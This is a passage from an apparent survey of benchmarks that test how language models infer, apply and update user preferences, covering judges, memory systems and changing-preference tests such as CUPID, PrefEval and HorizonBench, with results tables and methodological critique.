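The results without personalization are close to 1, as the second theorem predicts. Routing clearly helped both models. Retrieval helped only Qwen, and only slightly, while the soft prompt made no difference to Llama. A ratio of 1.79 means routing improved the score for 64% of users whose scores changed. Even in the oracle setting, where the model received the user's true strongest preference, the share was only 74%. Some requests, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style.

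Longer histories helped routing, raising its ratio on Qwen from 1.52 with one earlier prompt to 2.21 with four. The ratio also rose with more training users, from 1.23 with 500 to 1.79 with 4,000.

The number of training users matters because a model can't infer an arbitrary preference from the history alone. It might recognize that a new user is enthusiastic, but without feedback from the current mapping, it can't know what enthusiastic users want. Its response is still independent of $C$, so by the same proof its expected reward is zero. APM therefore tests whether a system can learn from other users which preference goes with which trait, then recognize the trait in someone new. In CUPID, by contrast, the user's own corrections contain the evidence about Dr. Chen.

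Random preferences give APM a clean baseline, but real preferences aren't random. People who write long, formal messages may be somewhat more likely to want formal answers, and a good assistant could reasonably start from that guess. In APM, such a guess counts as a shortcut and gives no advantage. This is useful for detecting stereotypes and judge bias, but an APM score doesn't show whether a system would please real people.

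### Testing judges on known errors

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests the judges. Each of its 403 scenarios contains a history, a request, a good response and a response with one deliberate error. In an under-personalized response, the model ignores information it should use or gives it too little weight. In an over-personalized response, the model uses information that doesn't apply or gives information too much weight. Other errors combine the two, such as following an old preference instead of the one that replaced it.

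In one scenario, a user needs a gift that costs less than $80 and works with Android. The faulty response recommends Android-compatible devices for $129 to $249. It looks personalized because the devices work with Android, but they all exceed the budget.

The judges read the full history and one response, then decided whether the response was right, under-personalized or over-personalized. Liu and colleagues ran five judges but published individual results for only four, citing release restrictions. The missing results are for Claude Opus 4.6, so the best published score may not be the best of the five. Two people also judged 100 of the scenarios. The table shows the percentage of errors that each judge recognized on those scenarios, and the percentage of good responses it wrongly rejected:

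| Judge | Under-personalized | Over-personalized | Mixed errors | Good responses rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 1.0 |
| Two people, average | 94.4 | 56.3 | 81.3 | 5.5 |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. On the full benchmark, a judge that called every response over-personalized would get credit for 67.7% of the errors, more than any of the four named judges, but it would also reject every good response. Kimi found the most errors of the four partly because it flagged responses readily.

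People were far better at noticing when a response had ignored something important. But they were worse than Kimi and GLM-5 at recognizing over-personalization, so they are an imperfect standard for that error. Their high score on mixed errors may be somewhat inflated, because they rated those responses in a separate round and could have guessed what kind of error to look for.

Judges often detected a problem but got its direction wrong. Across all five, they labeled 26.6% of under-personalized responses as over-personalized. Some of these responses also contained a small error of the opposite kind, but the figure was still 21.1% after Liu and colleagues removed every case in which either of two annotators had noticed one. Such mislabeling could lead a developer to make an assistant worse by restricting its use of preferences when it already ignores them.

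Finding the evidence was only a small part of the judges' difficulty. When Liu and colleagues highlighted the relevant parts of the history, the four named judges recognized only 1.5 to 4 percentage points more errors. In a test on 50 scenarios, removing the relevant parts raised the judges' average rate of rejecting good responses from 12.4% to 67.6%, while removing the same number of irrelevant turns raised it only to 14.4%. Without the evidence, a correct use of the user's preference can look made up, so a history shortened to save on judging costs should still include the evidence.

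These error rates don't transfer directly to CUPID or PrefEval. Liu and colleagues' judges had to work out from the history which preference applied, while CUPID's judge is given the target preference and only has to check the response against it. Liu and colleagues' results apply more closely to live assistants, where nobody has written down the right preference in advance.

The judges did much better when they compared the good and faulty responses side by side, picking the good one 89.0% of the time. When they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, the good one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs. They gave both responses the same score in another 35.9% of pairs, and scored the faulty one higher in only about 1%.

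Side-by-side comparison is therefore a better way to choose between two versions of an assistant. It doesn't show whether either version is good enough, since one response can win even when both are full of jazz clubs.

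## Running models and finding where they fail

To find out why a model scores badly, researchers can rerun the same items with one difficulty removed and measure how much the score rises. PrefEval does this mostly by changing the prompt, and CUPID by changing what the model receives.

### What a reminder changes

PrefEval's one-sentence reminder asks the model to "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference." It doesn't say what the preference is, but it does reveal that there is one and that it matters here. Zhao and colleagues ran four leading models of 2024 with and without it, on explicit preferences about restaurants:

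| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Three of the models scored the same at ten turns without the reminder, but for different reasons. GPT-4o could find and follow nearly every preference but didn't do so without the reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed on more than half of the questions with the reminder, so it must have had another difficulty as well.

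At 300 turns, only o1-preview kept the full gain. Zhao and colleagues caution that o1-preview reasons before answering and so uses more computation than the others. That may explain its success with the reminder, but the extra reasoning did not by itself make the model look for preferences. (The figures for GPT-4o at 300 turns are odd, because the text beside them says that the researchers skipped that run to save money.)

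These results all come from the restaurant topic, which is a hard one. With the reminder at 300 turns, the older Claude 3 Haiku followed 2% of restaurant preferences but 32% on average across PrefEval's 20 topics. Judging by the published percentages, the restaurant topic has 56 questions, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's drop from 9% to 5% amounts to two questions. Gemini's collapse at 300 turns is real, but it might have done better on other topics. PrefEval's public leaderboard has the same weakness because it covers the same topic at the same two lengths.

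On RealPref, Guo and colleagues used a reminder to recall the preference "indicated in the conversation history." This wording also tells the model where to look, so gains from it aren't strictly comparable with those from the other reminder.

### Retrieval, self-criticism and fine-tuning

Besides the reminder, Zhao and colleagues tried the embedding search and the self-critique method described earlier, and a prompt with five worked examples of reasoning from a preference to an answer. The table shows the percentage of explicit preferences followed, averaged over all 20 topics:

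| Method | Claude 3 Sonnet, 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns | Claude 3 Haiku, 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 13.4 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Reminder | 99.0 | 86.8 | 54.9 | 91.7 | 48.3 | 31.8 |
| Retrieval | 92.2 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 84.7 | 63.0 | 51.4 |
| Critique | 93.3 | 63.1 | 21.6 | 91.1 | 40.5 | 18.9 |
| Worked examples | 79.2 | 34.1 | 25.6 | 77.1 | 33.9 | 29.9 |

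It is fairer to compare retrieval with the reminder row than with no help, because the retrieval prompt also tells the model to follow any relevant preferences. Measured this way, the search made both models slightly worse at ten turns. At 300 turns, it added 15 points for Sonnet and 20 for Haiku, which is a rough estimate of how much they lost by failing to find the remark themselves. Haiku already needed the help at 70 turns, while Sonnet did not.

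Retrieving ten exchanges instead of five found the preference more often, but the model didn't follow it more often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the extra exchanges distracted the model.

Critique worked well in short conversations and badly in long ones, presumably because a model can't check its answer against a preference it can't find. No prompt was best for every model. At ten turns, Llama 3 70B followed only 46% of preferences with the reminder but 87% with critique, while the smaller Llama 3 8B followed 85% with the reminder. Testing with only the reminder would have made the larger model look weaker.

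Other parts of the conversation can also prompt a model to follow a preference. When the user stated further preferences on unrelated topics, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first one more often. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that seeing several preferences makes the model treat preferences in general as constraints on its answer. If so, a test history that places one preference among other people's chats may be harder than a real user's history, which contains many.

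Fine-tuning gave the clearest evidence that the models could follow preferences but didn't do so by default. Zhao and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer questions with the reminder and no unrelated chat. They trained the model on these answers for 16 of the topics, inserting up to ten unrelated turns before each question, and tested it without a reminder on the other four. It did better than the untrained model with retrieval. Since the model had written the training answers itself, it had mostly learned to do without a reminder what it could already do with one.

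The model trained with ten unrelated turns also performed much better with 70 turns than versions trained with fewer than ten. However, every training example contained a preference that the answer should follow, so the model may have learned to bring up preferences when they aren't relevant.

### CUPID's three runs

According to the *Dataset Card for CUPID Benchmark* (2025), each CUPID item includes the hidden preference. Anyone running the benchmark has to remove the preference and the session labels, and give the model only the request and the earlier dialogues.

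Kim and colleagues ran the generation task with three different inputs: the full history, only the sessions that share the target preference, and the target preference itself. Responses were scored out of 10, as before:

| Model | Full history | Relevant sessions only | Preference given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.68 | 8.95 | 9.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.16 | 8.61 | 9.63 |
| o3-mini | 6.76 | 8.10 | 9.72 |
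| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.78 | 8.05 | 9.41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.93 | 6.96 | 8.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.76 | 6.12 | 7.36 |

With the full history, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.84 points below a perfect score. Giving it only the relevant sessions recovered 1.45 points, about half of the shortfall. Stating the preference outright recovered another 1.02, a little over a third. The last 0.37 reflects either failures to follow the stated preference or strictness in the judge. This suggests that the largest loss came from failing to pick out the relevant sessions, a smaller one from missing the preference in them, and very little from failing to follow it.

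The result is similar on the inference task. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given only the relevant sessions, its F1 rose by about 20 points, which is 46% of the gap between its original score and 100. Precision and recall each rose by about 20 points, so the model made fewer irrelevant guesses and found more of the target.

Other models lost points at different stages. o3-mini lost more by misreading the relevant sessions (1.62 points) than by not finding them (1.34). Mistral 7B was still 2.64 points short when it was given the preference. That was half of its total shortfall, and a better memory system would do little to reduce that half.

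### What the oracle setting leaves mixed together

The oracle setting removes the need to choose sessions, but it also cuts the history from eight sessions to two, or from about 8,200 tokens to about 2,000. Kim and colleagues found that models generally did worse on longer CUPID histories, even though every history has eight sessions. Some of the 1.45 points may therefore come from the shorter input. Two extra runs would help separate the causes. One would replace the six removed sessions with neutral chat of the same length, and the other would keep all eight and mark the two that matter. If marking them helped nearly as much as deleting the rest, choosing the right sessions would be the main problem.

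The last step has a similar flaw. A model given the preference gets the exact sentence the judge uses for scoring, including details that the user's hints may never have conveyed. A careful person might read both Dr. Chen sessions and still not conclude that the proofs must be exhaustive. The 1.02 points attributed to poor reading therefore include an unknown amount that no reader could have gained from the sessions alone.

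CUPID tests more cleanly whether misleading sessions cause errors, because its contrastive items differ from its consistent ones only by replacing two unrelated sessions with two misleading ones. This change lowered the F1 score by just 2.3 points on average across the ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the most, 4.5 points, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly higher on the contrastive items.

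The deliberate trap therefore accounts for only a small part of the roughly 20 points that most models gained in the oracle setting. One likely reason is that every other session already shows at least one of the same user's preferences. A session about a different tool or event can mislead a model nearly as much as one for Dr. Park.

### Reading the failures

Kim and colleagues also read 50 poor inferences each from DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, taken from those with an F1 score below 20, and sorted them by cause:

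| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Used a preference from the wrong context | 86% | 40% |
| Inferred only what the request or common sense suggests | 10% | 50% |
| Relevant but too vague | 2% | 6% |
| Invented without evidence | 2% | 4% |

For the Dr. Chen request, DeepSeek-R1's most common error would be to infer that the user wants computational methods. Llama would more often infer that the user wants a clear, well-organized outline, which is true of almost anyone. DeepSeek-R1 was using the history, so marking or retrieving the right sessions should help it. Llama often seems to have answered from the request alone, so it might first need a prompt that makes it work through the sessions.

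The sample covers only bad failures, those that scored below 20. Vague inferences usually earn partial credit and so are left out, which means vagueness could be much more common than 2% or 6% among middling answers. With 50 cases per model, the larger percentages could also be off by ten points or more.

Some newer benchmarks include this kind of check in the run. *BenchPreS*, which tests whether models use stored preferences only where appropriate, also asked each model to recall the preferences. All ten models recalled every one, so forgetting could not explain their mistakes. In *PERMA* (2026), a benchmark of assistants with memory, a simulated user can respond to a faulty answer. The memory was probably incomplete if one round of feedback fixes the problem, and probably poor if the user has to explain a great deal.

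### What session summaries change

Assistants with memory often store notes on past chats instead of the chats themselves. Kim and colleagues imitated this by having each model summarize every session and then do both tasks from its own summaries:

| Model | Inference F1, full sessions | Inference F1, summaries | Response score, full sessions | Response score, summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
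| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 41.8 | 4.76 | 5.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2 | 43.0 | 4.93 | 5.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.6 | 50.1 | 5.78 | 6.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 46.4 | 6.47 | 7.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 53.3 | 7.16 | 7.57 |

Mistral 7B's inference score rose 13 points when it used its own summaries of the sessions, passing o3-mini's score on the full sessions. Since Mistral wrote the summaries, it could extract preferences from one session at a time and had trouble mainly with eight at once. Its recall rose 19 points and its precision 9. Kim and colleagues infer that summaries help models extract preferences from all the sessions, but not choose between those preferences.

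They conclude that summaries do little for strong models and may harm their performance by discarding information. This holds for inference, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 2.5 points with summaries and Gemini 2.0 Pro lost 2.8. But nine of the ten models, including these two, wrote better responses from summaries, though DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.02.

The improvement was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.03 points. Claude often failed to infer a preference and apply it in the same response, and summaries let it do much of the inferring beforehand. Mistral 7B improved a lot at inference, but its responses hardly improved, as one would expect of a model that struggles to follow a preference even when told what it is. Summaries also helped Gemini's responses a lot, but a developer who tested them on inference alone would have dropped them for Gemini and kept them for Mistral.

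### Why changing preferences looked easy

Eight of the ten models had their highest F1 scores on items where the user had changed their mind, and all ten wrote their best responses on these items. Kim and colleagues had expected models to do worst on them, because the history contains two opposite preferences for the same context.

The likely reason is that the relevant sessions come later in these histories than in the other two types. Kim and colleagues found that F1 scores rose as the relevant sessions appeared later, and concluded that models prioritize recent sessions.

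Position may not be the whole explanation. Changing items have four sessions about the current context factor instead of two, which could draw the model's attention to it. They also have a different target preference, which may be easier to guess. Since late positions come mostly from changing items, a plot of score against position can't separate these causes unless it covers only one item type.

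On average, the models' F1 scores were 5.3 points higher on changing items than on consistent ones when the models read full sessions, but only 1.6 points higher when they read summaries. If the changing targets were simply easier to guess, the advantage should have persisted with summaries. The smaller gap fits better with models losing track of early sessions in a long text, because summaries shorten the text and bring those sessions closer to the end.

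PrefEval usually puts the preference at the start of the conversation. The Claude 3 models had more trouble with preferences in the middle, so the benchmark's standard scores may overstate performance on preferences that come up halfway through.

A benchmark should vary where the relevant sessions appear in the chat history and report scores for each position. For each item, these sessions could appear early, in the middle and late, with the other sessions unchanged. If the item tests a changed preference, unrelated sessions could follow the new preference so that the latest session no longer contains the answer. It is easiest to set the order before writing the dialogues, because a session moved afterwards may refer to events that haven't happened yet. *PERMA* varies the distance between the evidence and the question and measures performance at each distance.

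### Where scores stand in late 2026

Most of the figures above are for models that their makers have since replaced several times. There appear to be no published CUPID results for 2026 models, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 of 55.8 is still the highest known score, but it is weak evidence of what current assistants can do.

PrefEval has newer results, mainly from people testing memory systems. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, introduced a system called HiPS. It reads a history in pieces of 4,000 tokens and rewrites a short memory after each one, following written rules about what to keep. Some rules apply to everyone and others only to users who don't fit the general pattern. The model then answers from the final memory. Han and colleagues trained it on PersonaMem and tested it on PrefEval's multiple-choice task with 50 turns of unrelated chat:

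| Method | Explicit preferences | Implicit preferences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full history | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| Similarity search | 47.4% | 32.4% |
| Mem0 | 57.6% | 46.4% |
| A-Mem | 62.3% | 52.8% |
| LightMem | 64.2% | 54.8% |
| MemAgent | 77.4% | 64.4% |
| MemSkill | 82.6% | 68.4% |
| HiPS | 89.2% | 69.4% |

With the full history, the model did no better than chance on implicit preferences. That baseline is low partly because most of the methods, including HiPS, used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. With histories of about the same length, the four older models that Zhao and colleagues tested scored between 42% and 58% on explicit preferences without a reminder. The table is good evidence that a well-trained memory can make up for a small model's weakness, but not that a leading model of 2026 needs one. MemSkill also used a different and much larger model, so its slightly lower score than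 HiPS on implicit preferences can't be attributed to the memory method alone.

These percentages can't be compared with results for written responses, such as the 3.3% for a model with the full history in the Leto tests. Random guessing alone would produce most of Han and colleagues' 32.4%, even though that score is about ten times higher.

Other recent studies changed the test in less visible ways. *From Volume to Value* (2026), on memory for phones and similar devices, used only PrefEval's explicit preferences. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* trained its method on 80% of each dataset and tested it on 10%, so the method could learn the style of the items, which HiPS could not do.

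Their "full context" baseline also contains only the user's messages, so some implicit preferences could be impossible to infer. For example, the dislike of pixel art in the video game dialogue can't be worked out without the assistant's descriptions of the games. Anyone reporting a new PrefEval score should therefore give the form of preference, the number of unrelated turns, the output scored, the prompt and the exact text the model received.

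Success on PrefEval also doesn't carry over to every kind of preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* tests preferences about how an assistant should interact, such as whether it should send reminders. In its tests, assistants with Mem0, another memory system called MemOS, or a simple search chose correctly about 50% of the time, no better than assistants without memory. Assistants with the same kinds of memory correctly answered most of PERMA's questions about the content users want.

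*JARVIS-Bench* (2026), the broadest recent test of leading models, uses different data, drawn from the daily records of 42 real users. It covers 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and tests each under five memory conditions, extending CUPID's comparison of three inputs. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% on implicit preferences when given the user's lifelong memory. This result can't be converted into a PrefEval or CUPID score, but it suggests that inferring preferences from long personal records is still an unsolved problem for the best models.

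The older benchmarks may also be too easy for such models to show differences between systems. *SimGuide* (2026), a study of how agents use stored descriptions of a user, compared several memory designs on its own benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B, all five planned comparisons showed a clear difference. With GPT-4o three did, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 only two did, because many tasks had perfect scores under several designs.

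When given the preference, most models in CUPID already scored 9.4 or above for their responses in 2025, close to the maximum of 10. If newer models also approach 10 with only the relevant sessions, the response score will no longer measure how well they read those sessions. *SimGuide* recommends reporting how many tasks reach the maximum alongside the average. This takes no extra effort and shows when a benchmark has become too easy to separate the models or methods being tested.

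## Testing preferences that change over time

Suppose a user says they like pizza and, several sessions later, mentions exploring gluten-free food after discovering an allergy. If the assistant then recommends an ordinary pizzeria, there are two possible reasons. The later session may not have been recalled, because a search missed it or the model overlooked it in a long history. Or the model may have had the session available but failed to update the preferences it had inferred. A better memory system would fix only the first problem.

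Most tests mark an answer wrong without distinguishing between possible causes of the error. CUPID's items on changing preferences have the same limitation, and they are also easier because the new preference appears late in the chat history.

Sorting wrong answers by type can give a first indication of why a model failed. In an example from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user prefers visual learning, later switches to reading, and separately changes a music preference to electronic. When asked for the user's current learning style, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual," although the user had said two messages earlier that this no longer applied. Answering "electronic" would have been a different error, because it would have confused two preferences. GPT-4o answered correctly from the same prompt.

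### PersonaMem

PersonaMem, the benchmark in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, has more than 180 simulated histories for 20 invented people. Each history contains 10, 20 or 60 sessions, which total about 32,000, 128,000 or one million tokens respectively. The sessions cover 15 kinds of task, such as travel planning, therapy and food recommendations. GPT-4o wrote a timeline of events for each person, including changes in preference and the reasons for them, and then turned the timeline into conversations.

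The model chooses one of four replies to a new message. The wrong replies use outdated or irrelevant information about the user. The researchers tested 15 models on seven types of question, with these average scores on the 128,000-token histories:

| What the reply has to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Recall why a preference changed | 72% |
| Describe how a preference changed over time | 62% |
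| Recall a fact the user shared | 46% |
| Recognize the latest preference | 43% |
| Recommend something that fits the current preference | 43% |
| Apply what it knows about the user to a new kind of task | 36% |
| Suggest something the user has not mentioned before | 18% |

Guessing would score 25%. The models were much better at describing how a preference had changed than at acting on the new preference, so forgetting is unlikely to explain all their errors. The researchers suggest that recounting every change encourages a model to think about the sequence. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because a reply that recounts the change also gives the model specific details to check against the history.

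Accuracy depended somewhat on how many sessions earlier the relevant preference had come up. It averaged 74% at one session, 46% at two and 37% at twenty, although it did not fall steadily in between.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at inference in CUPID, recognized the latest preference only 9% of the time. A score this far below chance suggests that the model favored certain wrong replies, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether those replies were outdated or irrelevant. PersonaMem's users also often state the change outright, such as by saying they now prefer Mediterranean food to Italian. A model can then succeed by finding the latest statement, without working out what an event means for the user.

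### Implicit changes in PersonaMem-v2

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) expanded the benchmark to 1,000 invented people and made most preferences implicit. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that happens to reveal their eating habits. Some preferences also change, as when someone who wanted vegetarian recipes starts a fitness routine and asks for high-protein meals.

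Across six OpenAI models, average accuracy was 40.1% for preferences that stayed the same and 35.4% for those that changed. This difference is weak evidence that change itself made the questions harder, because accuracy on changed preferences varied so much (±10.5 points).

Shortening the histories from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens by removing irrelevant conversations did not significantly improve performance. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is reasoning about the hints rather than handling long histories. However, the removed conversations were about debugging code and solving math problems, which a model could easily ignore when asked about food. The result doesn't show that models can find the right session among several on similar subjects.

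The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it for personalized answers to questions from the same generator. This raised its multiple-choice score considerably, to 53.8%, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. A version that kept only a 2,000-token memory of the user scored 55.2%. These are gains in overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the training improved memory, inference or updating.

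### How HorizonBench creates a changing user

*HorizonBench*, first released in April 2026 and revised in November, was designed to separate these abilities. Its generator sets how a user's preferences will change before it produces the conversations, so the researchers know the old preference, the new one and the cause of the change.

A language model invents life events that fit the user's profile and earlier events. When preferences are due to change, it writes a single event that affects several of them and gives each a new value and a reason for the change. A model then outlines and writes a conversation about the event. The simulated assistant may refer only to preferences it already knows or that the user has expressed in that conversation, which stops it from revealing the new preference by accident.

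In HorizonBench, the user mentions an event that changes a preference but does not state the new preference. If they did, an assistant could answer by retrieving the most recent statement, and the item would mainly test memory. Instead, the most recent statement may be outdated. RealPref's experience feedback also requires the model to infer a preference from what happened, but HorizonBench adds an older preference that the model has to abandon.

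For each test item, a model writes five replies, each reflecting a different value of the same preference. When the preference has changed, one reply reflects the old value. Five models then answer the item without the full history, and it stays in the benchmark only if all five are wrong. This left 4,245 of about 45,000 candidates, 59% of them about changed preferences.

The items come from 360 simulated users, each with about 159 conversations over six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash each generated the histories for 120 users.

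### From a life event to the expected answer

In one published item, a user in September likes emotional support in the form of stories. By November, after several life events, she prefers a step-by-step plan. Later, she is nervous about speaking publicly on investment in her neighborhood, and the model must choose a reply.

A user might tell the assistant that she froze at a residents' meeting and recovered only because a friend had written three numbered cues on a card. She never says that she wants numbered steps from the assistant. The model has to infer from the incident how she would now like to be supported, and replace the preference it learned in September.

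| Reply | Style | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | A story | Old preference |
| B | A three-step plan | Current preference |
| C | Reflective questions | Never her preference in this item |
| D | Quick tips | Never her preference in this item |
| E | Free-flowing empathy | Never her preference in this item |

The expected answer is B. If the model used no information about her preferences, its errors should be spread roughly evenly over the other four replies, with about 25% going to A, which matches her old preference. A much higher share would suggest that the model was still using that preference.

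But choosing A doesn't prove that the model failed to update, because it would also choose A if it had retained the evidence from September and lost the evidence from the meeting. A further experiment separates the two causes by making sure that the model has the later evidence.

### How often people's preferences change

The researchers based the rate and size of the changes on 83,024 ratings they collected from 160 people over 13 weeks. In seven surveys, two weeks apart, participants rated 52 recurring preferences, such as spicy food, crowds and competitive settings. They also described a new experience they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences related to it on a seven-point scale. Later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the preferences again.

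For event $e$, let $K_e(c)$ be the number of the six ratings that changed by at least $c$ points. The researchers count the event as changing the person's preferences if between two and five ratings did so. The rate is the share of events that meet this condition:

$$\text{rate}(c) = \frac{\text{number of events with } K_e(c) \text{ from 2 to 5}}{\text{number of all events}}$$

The researchers used 470 events that had happened or were underway. With the threshold $c$ set at three points, they got a rate of 17.5%. The rate depends heavily on this threshold and would be 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four.

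This calibration is better grounded than a language model's guess about how changeable people are. But some ratings would change over two weeks without any event, because of mood or careless answers. The calibration leaves out canceled and postponed events, which could have served as a comparison.

The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Planned experiences may also differ from the health problems and career changes in the simulated lives.

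The ratings show how often and how much preferences change, but not which new preference a particular event should produce. Someone who froze at a meeting might want a plan or might equally want more empathy.

### Whether the event determines the new preference

The researchers tested this premise on 60 items. Three annotators saw the user's profile, the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, then chose among the item's five possible values. The majority picked the intended value 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. For the 36 items where the event was the only evidence of the change, the figure was 83.3%.

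So annotators could usually infer the intended preference from the event, but they were told which preference to consider and saw only the relevant conversation. A model given the full history must first notice that an event in November affects a preference from September. The test also had only 60 items, so the true accuracy of the annotators' majority answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 93%.

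The replies are another source of uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read 5,000 replies one at a time and tried to identify the value each reply was supposed to express. Each model was right about 82% of the time. A model could therefore infer the new preference correctly and still choose the wrong reply because the intended one doesn't express that preference clearly.

However, ambiguous events do not explain most of the low scores. On the 42 items where all three annotators chose the intended value, the 25 models in the main test averaged 29.9% with the full history. There is no human score for complete items, which average 163,000 tokens. An earlier version of the paper reported majority accuracy of 56% to 64%, but those ratings came from development versions of the generator.

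### What the models scored

The main test covered 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | All items | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2 | 38.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 23.9 | 25.7 |
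| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 15.4 |
| Average of 25 models | 26.3 | 25.1 | 27.9 |

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. Most of the difficulty is therefore common to both.

Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. In the first version of the paper, the researchers attributed this to models choosing replies that fit the user's old preference, but GPT-5 also scored below chance on items where the preference hadn't changed, which have no outdated reply. A more likely cause is the filter, which removed every item that any of five models answered correctly without the full history. The correct reply is therefore seldom the one that looks best out of context, and a model that ignores the history and chooses the most generally appealing reply will score below chance. With a looser filter that kept items at least three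 of the five models got wrong, average accuracy was 38.9%.

The old preference accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers on changed items, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. The excess is roughly three in every hundred answers, and it came mostly from the histories that o3 generated, where the old preference's share was 38.2%. The share was close to 25% for the other two generators (25.7% and 24.6%). The main test is therefore fairly weak evidence that models keep using old preferences.

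### Separating forgetting from failure to update

The evidence is stronger in an experiment with 200 changed items and two newer models. The researchers first gave each model the full history, then only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. The shorter version reduced the median input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In a third run, they added one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

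| Input | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old preference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations, change implied | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations, change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations improved neither model's score, so forgetting was probably not the main problem. Having the user state the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, which suggests that the models had the evidence but often failed to infer the new preference from it. On the 109 items where the life event was the only evidence, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2%, no better than guessing, and 46.8% once the user stated the change.

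The added sentence might have helped only because it repeated the wording of the correct reply. To check, the researchers paraphrased it without the words that name the new value. GPT-6 Astra still gained 16.9 points, while an irrelevant sentence about clearing an email inbox made almost no difference.

The result is less clear for Gemini 4 Argon. The paraphrase added 6.7 points and the irrelevant sentence added 4.6, but the irrelevant sentence also mentioned the life event and may have drawn the model's attention back to it. Either way, not all of Gemini's 11-point gain can be credited to learning the new preference.

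GPT-6 Astra also chose the wrong reply in 51% of cases after the user had stated the change, so failure to infer the new preference can't explain those errors. Some probably come from replies that don't express their intended value clearly, and others from the model not applying what it was told.

Memory notes did not solve the problem. Each model was told to write up to 400 words about the user from the relevant conversations, recording any changed preference and its cause, and then answered from those notes. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58.0% to 42.0%. A model that misses an event's significance while reading is unlikely to put the right conclusion in its notes, and condensing the conversation may also remove evidence it needs later.

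### Other tests of changed preferences

A simpler way to separate retention from updating is to ask repeatedly about the same user. *DynamicMem* (2026) scores retention on facts that have stayed true since the first checkpoint and updating on facts that have changed. Of the five memory systems it tested, SimpleMem retained preferences best at the second checkpoint but later declined the most, as it repeatedly condensed its records. On changed preferences, HippoRAG2 averaged 68%, compared with 56% to 59% for the others. Averaging over both kinds of question would hide these differences.

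*STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly conflicts with an older memory. Models that recognized the conflict did not always use the updated information, and they were easily misled by requests that assumed the old information was still true. For example, if the user with the gluten allergy asks which pizzeria to book, a model may recommend one as if the user could still eat regular pizza. The metric in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) rewards the use of valid memories and penalizes reliance on obsolete ones.

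Benchmarks can also derive preference changes from users' behavior instead of inventing events. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than a million social media interactions and treats repeated changes in what a user engages with as evidence of a changed preference, and isolated contradictions as noise. But the underlying dataset protects privacy by pooling the histories of about ten people with similar interests and resampling from the pool, so an apparent change may combine the behavior of different people.

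In real use, an assistant may not have enough evidence to choose between an old preference and a new one. Dey and colleagues object that existing benchmarks, including HorizonBench, don't label how reliable a preference still is. After the residents' meeting, a sensible assistant might ask the user whether she wants a plan this time, but each of HorizonBench's five replies already follows a particular style.

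## Testing when a preference should not be used

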